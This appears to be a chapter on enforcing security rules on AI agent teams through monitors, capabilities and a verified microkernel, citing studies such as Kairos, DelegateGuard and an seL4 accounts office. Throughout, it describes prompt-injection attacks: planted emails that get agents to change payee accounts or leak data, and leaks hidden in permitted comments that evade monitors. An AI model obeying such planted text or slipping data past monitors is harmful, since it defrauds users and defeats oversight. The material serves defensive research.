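A monitor also can't enforce the rule "Private records never influence outgoing mail," but for a different reason. Suppose the mail agent can read the personnel files, and proposes Tuesday for a client meeting if the firm is about to dismiss the client's contact, and Wednesday otherwise. An email that says "Tuesday" contains nothing private, and an innocent agent might send the same one. But a client who knows the pattern learns about the dismissal. To find the leak, the monitor would have to compare two runs that differ only in the personnel file, but it observes only one run.

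Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a rule about a system's whole set of traces. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, and a system obeys it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system. One example is *noninterference*, which in its original form requires that for every trace the system has another with the secret inputs removed and the same public events. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

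Forbidding more actions can break a hyperproperty, though it can't break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options makes the program always output the secret. So a monitor that only blocks actions could create a leak.

In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule about single traces, which prevents leaks but also forbids a lot of harmless behaviour. Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file is a crude example. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a finer one for agents that run commands on a computer. Every file carries a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and the label follows the data. An agent may upload a public report. If it then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive,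 and the monitor refuses the same upload command it allowed before.

Tether can't track what a program does with data internally, so it assumes that anything the program writes may contain what it read earlier. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label even if the script copied nothing. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs and stopped every in-scope attack. The result on attacks is weaker than it looks because the scope excluded attacks through channels that Tether doesn't trace in detail and attacks that break no rule about data flow.

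Strict noninterference would be useless for most assistants. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free. The calendar is private, but it has to influence outgoing mail for the assistant to do its job. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model immune to prompt injection. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak.

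He wrote these definitions in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. A monitor consists of a starting state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state after other events. In the simplest case, the state is the set of tools the agent may use, and reading an untrusted email removes some tools from that set. Each request and the monitor's reply form a single step, so the agent can't act between them.

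The definitions reveal differences between monitors that are easy to miss. Suppose a user has to approve each email, and the approval covers the next email whatever it contains. An agent that has read a malicious message can use the approval to send private data instead. This attack fails if the approval covers only the exact text. Even then, the monitor's decisions may reveal information about the private data to an attacker who can time the messages. If the data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the monitor lets the injected email through and the reply arrives one step early.

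### Monitors that edit

Real monitors can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and determines which actions reach the outside world. The paper requires the monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

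| What the monitor can do | An example | What this means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop the office at an unapproved payment | The monitor can end its work |
| Suppress | Drop an insecure login, in case a secure one follows | It carries on, but some of its actions have no effect |
| Insert | Show a cable-car passenger's ticket to the driver | The monitor acts in its name |
| Suppress and insert | Hold back "take apples" until "pay for apples", then release both | The monitor decides when its actions become real |

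If a program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must forward each permitted action before looking at the next, all four types of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The ability to suppress or insert actions helps when the monitor may change the actions in a run, or their timing, as long as the run's meaning stays the same. An *edit automaton*, which can do both, can then enforce any rule about single traces that a computer can check, provided that every run ends. It holds actions back until those so far form a permitted trace, then releases them together.

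*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to programs that run indefinitely. An edit automaton can still enforce some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit", by withholding the program's actions until the audit. But it can't generally enforce "whoever opens a resource eventually closes it" when there are several resources. A well-behaved program might always have at least one open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could safely release the actions it was withholding.

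This method also works only if the monitor can pretend an action has happened. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. In theory, an edit automaton enforces this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. But if the supplier confirms only after receiving the money, the confirmation will never arrive.

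Each extra power also moves the enforcer further from enforcing rules and closer to managing the office. If it suppresses an action without telling the agent, the agent keeps working from false beliefs. Delaying actions lets the enforcer choose which agent goes first, which is the scheduling problem that microkernel designers found hard to keep out of the kernel. Inserting actions is the biggest step, because it makes the enforcer a manager. To make sure that the firm pays its bills, for example, the enforcer would need its own capability for the bank and would have to choose which bill to pay when there isn't enough money for all of them.

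### Holding actions back in practice

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents, also called Kairos, as an application of these ideas. Kairos can delay actions as well as allow or refuse them, because an attack and honest work often begin in the same way. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project follows an online guide that tells it to install a small script, which will run whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many honest guides include the same step. This script tries to steal a secret key, but nobody can tell until it runs.

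Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine and controls every route out of it. A fixed policy releases actions that rest on trusted sources and blocks those that a rule forbids. It defers the rest, and the agent carries on as if they had happened. File changes go into a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent sends a request and doesn't need the real reply, Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Kairos has to decide immediately on requests to fetch information, because the agent needs the answer. In the example, the script runs against the agent's copy, the policy blocks the theft, and Kairos discards the script.

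A second language model or a person reviews the deferred actions and decides whether to allow them. The reviewer can't overrule the policy's refusals, so a mistaken approval can release only an action the policy deferred. If the reviewer refused every deferred action, Kairos would be an ordinary strict monitor.

Hempel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a standard collection of office-like tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.7% of the time with Kairos. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos, about the same as without any defence. A strict version that refused every action the policy didn't clearly allow stopped attacks about equally well, but completed only 42.7% of tasks. Being able to wait and consult a judge therefore roughly doubled the number of tasks completed,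 with no visible loss of security.

The figures probably make Kairos look slightly better than it is. In these tests the agent and the judge were both GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The tools were simulated, so the experiments tested the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine's isolation. In a separate test with a weaker agent, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.8% of the time. Kairos also recognises private data by matching text, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise that data. If it does, they promise only that every action still has to pass the monitor.

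Delaying actions can also make the agent less successful at its tasks. Kairos can undo changes to files, but it can't undo what the agent has read. After a refusal, the agent may still remember a reply that nobody sent, so Kairos has to notify it that the action never took place. On a set of more open-ended tasks under attack, the agent kept 90% of its usual success rate when it had to continue past one held action, and 62% when there were two or more.

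### Good outcomes

Schneider gives an example of how little the narrowest monitor can guarantee. Once a customer pays for a service, the seller may do nothing except provide it. The monitor can enforce this rule, but it can't stop the seller from taking the payment and then doing nothing at all.

An agent can satisfy every safety property that a monitor can enforce by doing nothing, just as an office that does nothing makes no forbidden payments. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every request passes his security test, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks before each action could help agents complete more tasks, by preventing errors that would have corrupted a database beyond recovery. But the agents still had to find the right action themselves.

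An enforcer with only safety rules to uphold could therefore do its job perfectly by stopping everyone. To protect the agents, its specification has to include the transparency requirement, which says that the enforcer must leave permitted actions alone. For an enforcer that can only allow or refuse actions, "never refuse a permitted action" is itself a safety property, so a wrongful refusal happens at a definite moment and someone can identify it in the records. An enforcer that can also delay actions could hold a permitted payment indefinitely without refusing it, and nobody could prove that it wasn't about to let the payment through. This kind of enforcer therefore needs deadlines of its own.

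## How authority is granted, passed on and taken back

The payment gate protects the firm's money only because nothing else holds a capability for the bank, and someone could later grant another. An enforcer therefore also needs rules about granting capabilities. These rules are easy to get wrong because grants that each look harmless can be dangerous together.

### Names and keys

Most computer systems decide access by identity. When an agent requests a file by name, the system identifies the agent and checks for it on the file's access list. In a capability system, the agent instead presents a capability for the file. Like a door key, a capability gives access to whoever holds it, so the system doesn't need to identify the agent. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea of capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

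Access lists and capabilities can record the same rights. In a table of rights like Anderson's, each column is an access list for one file, and each row is a list of one agent's capabilities. The two methods differ when one program acts on behalf of another.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates code into a form the machine can run.

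1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing records.
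4. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and let it write over the records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, but no way to indicate which it was using, so Hardy calls it a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone other than its programmer added the licence.

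None of the obvious repairs worked well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some users had a right to write there. Protecting only BILL wasn't enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would get more. Tymshare let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

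Capabilities remove the fault. The compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without a capability for BILL cannot direct the output there, even if they know the file's name.

The same attack could happen in the accounts office. Suppose a reporting agent writes summaries for the other agents and also keeps the ledger of approvals. A planted email makes the mail agent request a summary and name the ledger as the file to save it in. An enforcer that checks identity would allow this, because the reporting agent has permission to write to the ledger. If the mail agent has to supply a capability for the destination, the attack fails because it has none for the ledger.

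But this remedy is less secure with language models than with a compiler. Hardy's compiler would always use each capability where its programmer had specified, whereas a model chooses which capability to use at every step. A persuasive email might therefore lead the reporting agent to use its own capability for the ledger. The firm would do better to have ordinary code pick the destination, or to withhold the ledger capability while the agent is working on somebody else's request.

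### Passing on less, and taking it back

*Delegation* is passing authority on to another agent, and *attenuation* is passing on a weaker version of it. For example, the firm's owner, who can spend any amount from the bank account, might give the payment agent a capability for payments of up to £1,000. The payment agent might then give an auditing agent a capability that only lets it see the balance.

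*Revocation*, taking authority back, is easy with an access list, since the owner removes a name. It is harder with capabilities, because the holder may have passed copies to agents the owner doesn't know about. Earlier analyses had supposedly proved that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that these proofs covered only the arrangement of access rights and left out what programs do with them.

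Their solution puts a small program, called a forwarder, between the holder and the resource. The owner gives the payment agent a capability for the forwarder instead of one for the bank, and the forwarder passes each request on to the bank until the owner switches it off. This also disables any copies of the capability, since they all lead to the same forwarder. A forwarder can also attenuate the agent's authority, for instance by refusing payments above £1,000.

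*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority, a difference the forwarder also illustrates. An agent's *permissions* are what it can do directly with the capabilities it holds, while its *authority* also includes what it can bring about through other programs. The payment agent has permission to use the forwarder and, through it, authority over the bank account. When the owner switches the forwarder off, the agent loses that authority but keeps all its permissions, so someone who checked only permissions would miss the change.

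A list of permissions can also understate an agent's authority. The mail agent, for example, has some authority over approvals if the approval agent believes what it says. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally distinguishes two ways to put an upper bound on such authority. The first considers only which objects can reach which others, and assumes the worst about what they will do. The second also uses knowledge of how they behave. An enforcer can use the tighter, behavioural bound for a forwarder, because the forwarder's code is short enough to read. The enforcer has no comparable description of a language model, so it has to assume that the approval agent may do anything its capabilities allow.

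### Predicting a leak

Before the office starts running, its designer would like to know whether the mail agent could ever gain the right to make payments. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every access-control system.

Their model uses a table of rights like Anderson's and a fixed set of commands that change it. A command first checks that certain rights are in certain cells of the table. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys an agent or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. A right *leaks* when a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before, and the starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak.

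Most systems are supposed to let people share things, so a leak in this sense isn't necessarily bad. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing from the table anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on, and then checking whether the rest could spread it.

The proof turns an access-control system into a computer. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a tape of cells, each containing a symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to the machine's current state. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by an agent that owns the agent for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the agent has over itself, and a further right marks the position of the head and the state of the machine. Each move of the machine becomes a command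 that checks these rights and replaces them. If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates another agent.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Despite the theorem, people can still prove that a particular office is safe. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm that always works for systems in which every command has only a single step. But an agent in such a system can't create a file and become its owner in one command, so this class leaves out almost everything people would want to build. Banning the creation of new agents and objects also makes safety decidable, but the general method probably takes exponential time. Thirty years later, in *The Foundational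 work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the original paper, one of them in its analysis of single-step systems, though the main theorem still holds.

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "the mail agent never gets the right to pay" without predicting whether the right will leak. The rule is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by refusing any grant that would break it. This works only for leaks that somebody thought to forbid. It also leaves the designer unsure whether the rule will keep blocking ordinary work, as it would if the agents could finish a common task only by giving the mail agent that right.

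### A leak in four permitted steps

The alternative is to restrict the rules for granting rights until the question is easy to answer. The *take-grant model*, developed in the 1970s, does this with two special rights and four rules. It represents the system as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to everything it has rights over.

- **Take.** An agent with the take right over something can copy any right which that thing holds.
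- **Grant.** An agent with the grant right over something can give it a copy of any right the agent itself holds.
- **Create.** An agent can create a new agent or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** An agent can give up any of its own rights.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, illustrates the rules with a short chain of grants that also applies to the office. Suppose the mail agent has the grant right over the payment agent, so that it can give the payment agent access to each new invoice. In this example, the payment agent directly holds the right to pay from the bank account, with no payment gate in between. The designer expects rights to move only from the mail agent to the payment agent.

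| Step | Rule | New right |
|---|---|---|
| The mail agent creates a folder | Create | Mail agent: take and grant over the folder |
| The mail agent gives the payment agent the grant right over the folder | Grant | Payment agent: grant over the folder |
| The payment agent puts its right to pay in the folder | Grant | Folder: pay from the bank account |
| The mail agent takes that right out of the folder | Take | Mail agent: pay from the bank account |

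The rules allow every step, but the mail agent can now pay anyone. Rights can move either way along a take or grant arrow if the agents at both ends cooperate. The designer wrongly assumed that a grant arrow carries rights in only one direction.

This is also why the question can be answered quickly. The algorithm groups all agents connected by take or grant arrows, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Snyder calls such a group an island, and each member can get any right that another member holds. The algorithm then looks for bridges, which are certain paths through passive objects that let rights pass from one island to another. Lipton and Snyder (1977) gave an early version for graphs in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, so the check takes about ten times as long for a firm with ten times as many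 agents and arrows. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that this holds even though agents can create any number of new objects.

The payment agent had to help in the third step. Snyder has a stricter test for *theft*, where an agent gets a right that no original holder ever grants to anyone. By this test the bank account is secure, because no one has or can get the take right over the payment agent. But an agent that obeys planted text might give away the right to pay, so the firm should rely on the test that assumes everyone cooperates.

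The designer can close the leak by removing the mail agent's grant right and having it leave invoices in a folder that the payment agent can only read. No take or grant arrow then connects the two agents, and no sequence of steps can move a right between them. Bishop adds rules for tracing information, under which anything the mail agent writes in the folder still reaches the payment agent. The algorithm can guarantee that the mail agent never gets permission to pay, but the mail agent may still have authority over payments, because the payment agent may act on what it reads.

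### Delegation that can only narrow

Bishop describes another kind of system for which the question is decidable. In such a system, a new agent never has more rights than its creator, and two types of agent can't create each other, whether directly or through their descendants. Several systems for AI agents now enforce a rule like the first restriction.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor of the same name for agents that hand parts of a job to other agents. Their example is a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract. An orchestrator, the agent that organises the job, reads the contract and delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a planted clause telling the agents to send its contents to an outside address. Each agent's grant lists what it may do:

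| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential contract clauses | Confidential contract clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user's reply, internal storage | The user's reply |
| Further delegation | A set number of levels | Fewer levels |

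DelegateGuard creates the worker's grant only if every line of it is within the orchestrator's own grant. It then checks each action an agent proposes against that agent's grant. The worker can't send anything to the outside address, because its grant doesn't list that address as a destination, and it can't create a helper with wider rights than its own. If the user cancels the job, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant that descends from it, because a worker may still have the job in its queue and start on it after the cancellation.

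Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five kinds of office work. Two small open models from 2024 followed the planted instructions in 42 and 44 of the attacks, and DelegateGuard blocked every resulting action. This mostly confirms that the code works as designed, since each attack required an action outside the agent's grant. In longer runs, where the agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacks without the monitor and 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless jobs.

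All nine leaks happened in code review, where the worker's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. A worker with permission to post there can put a secret in the comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this will defeat any monitor that ignores the content and the amount of what an agent sends, because such a monitor treats a comment containing the secret the same as an honest one. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped these leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate jobs.

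Another test compared DelegateGuard, a capability-based monitor, with a plain list of permitted destinations. In 26 attacks by an adversary that mostly stayed within its granted authority, DelegateGuard and the list each let three leaks through. Capabilities had an advantage in ten other cases, where an agent acted after its job had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

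*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule for combining the limits on two agents. When one agent calls another, the call runs under the stricter of their two security levels. It can use only the tools and data that both agents may use, and it gets the smaller of their budgets. If either agent would need human approval for an action, the call needs it too. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined limits are at least as strict as each agent's own, and no stricter than needed to satisfy both.

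When an agent calls others, the runtime has to set aside money from the caller's budget for each call, so that the shares never add up to more than the caller has left. If the runtime only limited each share to the caller's remaining budget, an agent with £100 left could call three others at once and give each £100, and together they could spend £300.

Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with a conventional one that checks each user's role and each agent's list of tools. The test used 1,936 recorded actions, 842 of which broke some policy.

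| Measure | Conventional checks | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Calls that ran at a lower security level than the caller's | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Permitted actions wrongly held up | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

The same people wrote both the test cases and the policies, so the 94.8% may not carry over to another firm. The zero is what the rule should produce if the code is correct, so the failures are more informative. The system missed 9 of 43 attempts to escape from an isolated environment or reach a forbidden network, mainly because it had the wrong description of what a command did. The algebra correctly combines the facts it receives, but someone still has to make sure those facts are accurate.

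Narrowing permissions at every call to those that both sides hold can block legitimate work. It would have stopped users of Hardy's compiler from overwriting BILL, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics in STAT, which its users couldn't access. In the office, the mail agent has no access to the bank, so a payment agent would lose its own access during any call from the mail agent. To get a bill paid, the firm would need a caller that already had the right to pay.

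If an agent can delegate only authority it already has, the agent at the top must start with all the authority that any agent below it will need. This makes the top agent a much more valuable target. Hardy's solution avoids this problem by letting the deputy keep its own capability and giving the caller only the right to make a request. The payment gate works the same way.

### Who holds the first capabilities

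Every chain of grants starts with a person or program whose authority comes from outside the chain. In DelegateGuard, a trusted program turns the user's request into the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked perfectly. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which agents can acquire new tools and start new agents but can't give themselves more authority over anything that already exists. Restoring an agent from an old saved copy doesn't bring back rights revoked since the copy was made, but whoever runs the host system can still deliberately grant more later. Zhang also counts the administrator as part of the trusted computing base, because someone with direct access to the database could alter the system's records.

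Snyder proved that in the take-grant model, an agent that starts alone in an empty system can build any arrangement of rights among others, and none of them can ever get a right over it. The take and grant rules only copy rights that somebody already holds, and the create rule gives rights only over something new. None of these rules can produce a right over the first agent, because nobody holds one at the start.

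Whoever holds the first capabilities can undo every other rule. The firm's owner could issue a second capability for the bank that bypasses the payment gate, and a flawless enforcer would uphold it. Even an enforcer with the fewest possible duties needs a rule about who this person is, how they can act and who replaces them. The test for what belongs in the core doesn't provide that rule, because it applies only after somebody has decided what the system is for.

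The simplest rule gives the root authority to one person. That person can correct mistakes quickly, but a stolen password would expose everything. Requiring several people to act together is safer but slower. A firm with three partners could let any one of them revoke a capability but require two to issue one, because a mistaken grant may lose money for good, while a mistaken revocation delays payments until somebody restores the capability. Even so, a partner could threaten to cut off every agent to get concessions from the others.

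A system can also be set up so that nobody holds root authority while it runs. The first agent can set up the others and then give up its own rights, or the designers can fix every capability at the start, as the seL4 team does in the system the next section describes. No agent can then persuade anyone to grant new capabilities, but nobody can correct a bad grant without stopping the system. Whoever can stop it and restart it with different capabilities still holds root authority.

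If the enforcer held root authority, it could rewrite the rules it enforces, which would make it a ruler. If it were strong enough to overpower states, it might not matter who was listed as holding the first capabilities, because nobody could stop the system and restart it with a different list. Anyone who proposes such an enforcer has to decide before switching it on whether anyone will be able to change its duties.

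## A team of AI agents on a verified microkernel

In the accounts office that Alhindi built on seL4, the designer fixes every capability before the system starts. This makes the office inflexible, but it also means that someone can work out in advance what the whole team could do.

### Five agents and five tools

Besides the email, invoice, approval and payment agents, the office has a coordinator, which takes requests from the user and divides up the work. The five tools are the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a simulated bank, and a ledger of who did what. Agents can add entries to the ledger but can't change existing ones.

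Agent software typically runs all its agents and tools as one program, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the authority of all of them. Alhindi gives each agent and each tool its own compartment, with its own memory and, at first, no access to any other compartment. Inside an agent's compartment, a short loop sends the conversation to the language model GPT-4o-mini and attempts whatever step the model returns. The loop contains no permission checks because the kernel allows or blocks each step.

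To call a tool, an agent needs a capability for a channel to it. The bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions, so that no agent has access to the whole bank: approving a payment, making a payment, looking up the bank's status and registering a payee. Of the bank's functions, the approval agent can use only approval, and the payment agent cannot approve anything, so neither can make a payment alone. The email agent has a channel only to the inbox.

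The bank and ledger tools also have to identify which agent is calling. Each of these capabilities carries a *badge*, a number that the kernel passes to the tool with every call and that the agent can't change. A hijacked invoice agent can write a false entry in the ledger, but the entry will still carry the invoice agent's name.

A tool call makes the caller wait for the reply, and an agent may take minutes to finish a task, so agents hand work to each other through shared memory instead. Two agents that are allowed to work together share a pair of memory regions. The agent that assigns the work can write to the first region, and the other agent can only read it. The second region is for replies, and the permissions are reversed. If an agent tries to write to a region it can only read, the kernel stops it.

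Each agent also has its own budget of processor time, 20 milliseconds in every scheduling period. Tools run on their caller's budget, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank with requests uses up only its own time. The budgets don't cover the language model, which all five agents share.

A supervisor in a separate compartment can stop one agent while the others keep running. It stops an agent when the kernel reports that the agent has tried to access memory it isn't allowed to use, or when the coordinator asks. Letting the coordinator request this is risky, because a planted message could persuade it to have the approval agent stopped.

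Including drivers and networking, the office has 22 compartments, 43 channels and 74 memory regions. The designer writes only a short policy file that lists each agent's tools and colleagues, and software generates everything else. But the full list of kernel objects and capabilities is 60,207 lines long, so a program has to check it.

### The Rule of Two

Alhindi's check starts from a rule of thumb for single agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection, and limits the damage by allowing an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

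- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties. A spam message could contain instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or can send a message only after a person has checked it. If a job needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

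The rule builds on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which covers only the theft of private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader rule because planted text can also make an agent do damage without stealing data. In a later addition, he objected that the rule treats an agent with only untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, though such an agent can still do harm. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

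### Checking the whole team

Each agent in a team can follow the rule while the team as a whole still has all three properties. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of agent teams and describes attacks in which planted text passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches one with a powerful tool.

Alhindi's check looks for such routes in three steps:

1. For each agent *a*, list the functions it can call, F(*a*). Then label the functions: U marks a source of untrusted text, P marks a source of private data, and C marks the power to change something or send it out.
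2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second. It can do this through a shared memory region, or by writing to a tool that the second agent reads.
3. Start from the agents that hold a U function and follow the arrows. R(U) is the set of all agents this reaches, including the starting ones. Find R(P) in the same way for private data.

The team breaks the rule if

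∃ *a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(*a*) carries C.

An agent fails the check if it can change things and both untrusted text and private data can reach it. Each of the five agents in the office passes when checked alone, but four fail when checked as members of the team.

| Agent | Untrusted input (U) | Private data (P) | Can change (C) | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | None | Nothing | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
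| Invoice | None | Firm's records | Ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Ledger, payees, which agents run | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Approval | None | Firm's records | Approvals, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Payment | None | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |

Text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents when they read the invoice agent's notes in the ledger. The ledger is meant to reveal breaches, but the agents also use it as a shared notebook, which is discouraged under Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Stopping the approval and payment agents from reading the ledger wouldn't be enough, because the text could still reach them in work handed over by the coordinator.

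This graph is more trustworthy than a diagram someone draws of the team. The program builds it from the same specification that the kernel enforces, so an agent can't use a channel or link that the graph lacks. But a person still has to supply the labels, and if they forget to mark a source as untrusted, the check will pass a team that it should fail.

The check is also very cautious, because it assumes that any text an agent receives may influence everything the agent later passes on. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied the drawbacks of similar caution when a monitor applies it at run time. In their simulation, which used no language models, an agent that touched sensitive data got a permanent "sensitive" label. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced such a label or ran under one, because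 a monitor is likely to block those calls.

Sending everything through a central coordinator made the labels spread further. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, it raised that share by about five percentage points compared with letting agents pass results directly to whoever needed them. Restricting the sensitive tools to particular agents helped, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of the team can fully solve the problem and that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

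In the simulation, a team in which every agent was linked to every other did as well as the ideal arrangement, because labels spread only with messages that agents actually sent. Alhindi's check would fail almost any such team, since it counts every link an agent could use. Designers who want to pass the check before the system starts therefore have a reason to remove unnecessary links that they wouldn't have if they used only a monitor that tracks labels at run time.

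### A parser in place of an agent

The office needs only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier from each email. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program without a language model, which extracts these fields or reports that the message isn't an invoice. No agent then reads the rest of the email, and the repaired team passes the check.

The team passes because the check doesn't trace untrusted text through the parser. It assumes the fields are too restricted to carry an instruction. The actual code has to enforce that restriction, because if the parser accepted any text of any length as a supplier's name, an attacker could put an instruction there.

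Alhindi then ran each team 40 times on a mailbox with three genuine invoices. Two came in legitimate emails. The third came from a supplier's usual address, but the email also included a planted request to change the supplier's bank account, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox.

| Outcome in 40 runs | Original team | Repaired team |
|---|---|---|
| The planted note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
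| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 | 0 |
| The payment agent paid the attacker | 0 | 0 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker got no money because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the new account stayed on the bank's list, so the next payment would have gone there.

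Zero failures in 40 runs could occur even if the true failure rate were several per cent. Better evidence that the repair worked is that no part of the note reached any agent.

The attack also supports Willison's objection to the Rule of Two. It needed untrusted text and the power to change the list of payees, but it did not use the coordinator's private data. If the firm had only removed the coordinator's access to private data, the coordinator would have satisfied the formula and the same email could still have worked. Meta's wording is slightly better here, because a bank's list of payees may count as a "sensitive system", whereas Alhindi's P label covers only private data. A stricter check would flag any agent that untrusted text can reach and that can make an important change.

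Yang and colleagues warn against attributing a team's failure to teamwork without comparing the team with a version that lacks the interaction. The repaired team provides that comparison for the route from the email to the coordinator. But Alhindi didn't test a single agent with all the tools, so the experiment can't show how much safer splitting the work among five agents made the office.

A parser won't help an agent that summarises customers' complaints, because that agent needs the whole text. For such cases, Alhindi suggests removing the links that spread the text, or making sure that any agent the text reaches either has no private data or can't act. The check can then show whether the change is enough.

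### The AgentDojo test

AgentDojo, the test that Hempel and colleagues used for Kairos, can also measure how much the kernel's limits help a single agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 tasks in four simulated settings, such as banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Pairing each task with every attacker goal for its setting gives 629 attack cases. Each case plants the attacker's text in the data that the agent's tools return. Ordinary code then checks the simulated setting to see whether the agent did its task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

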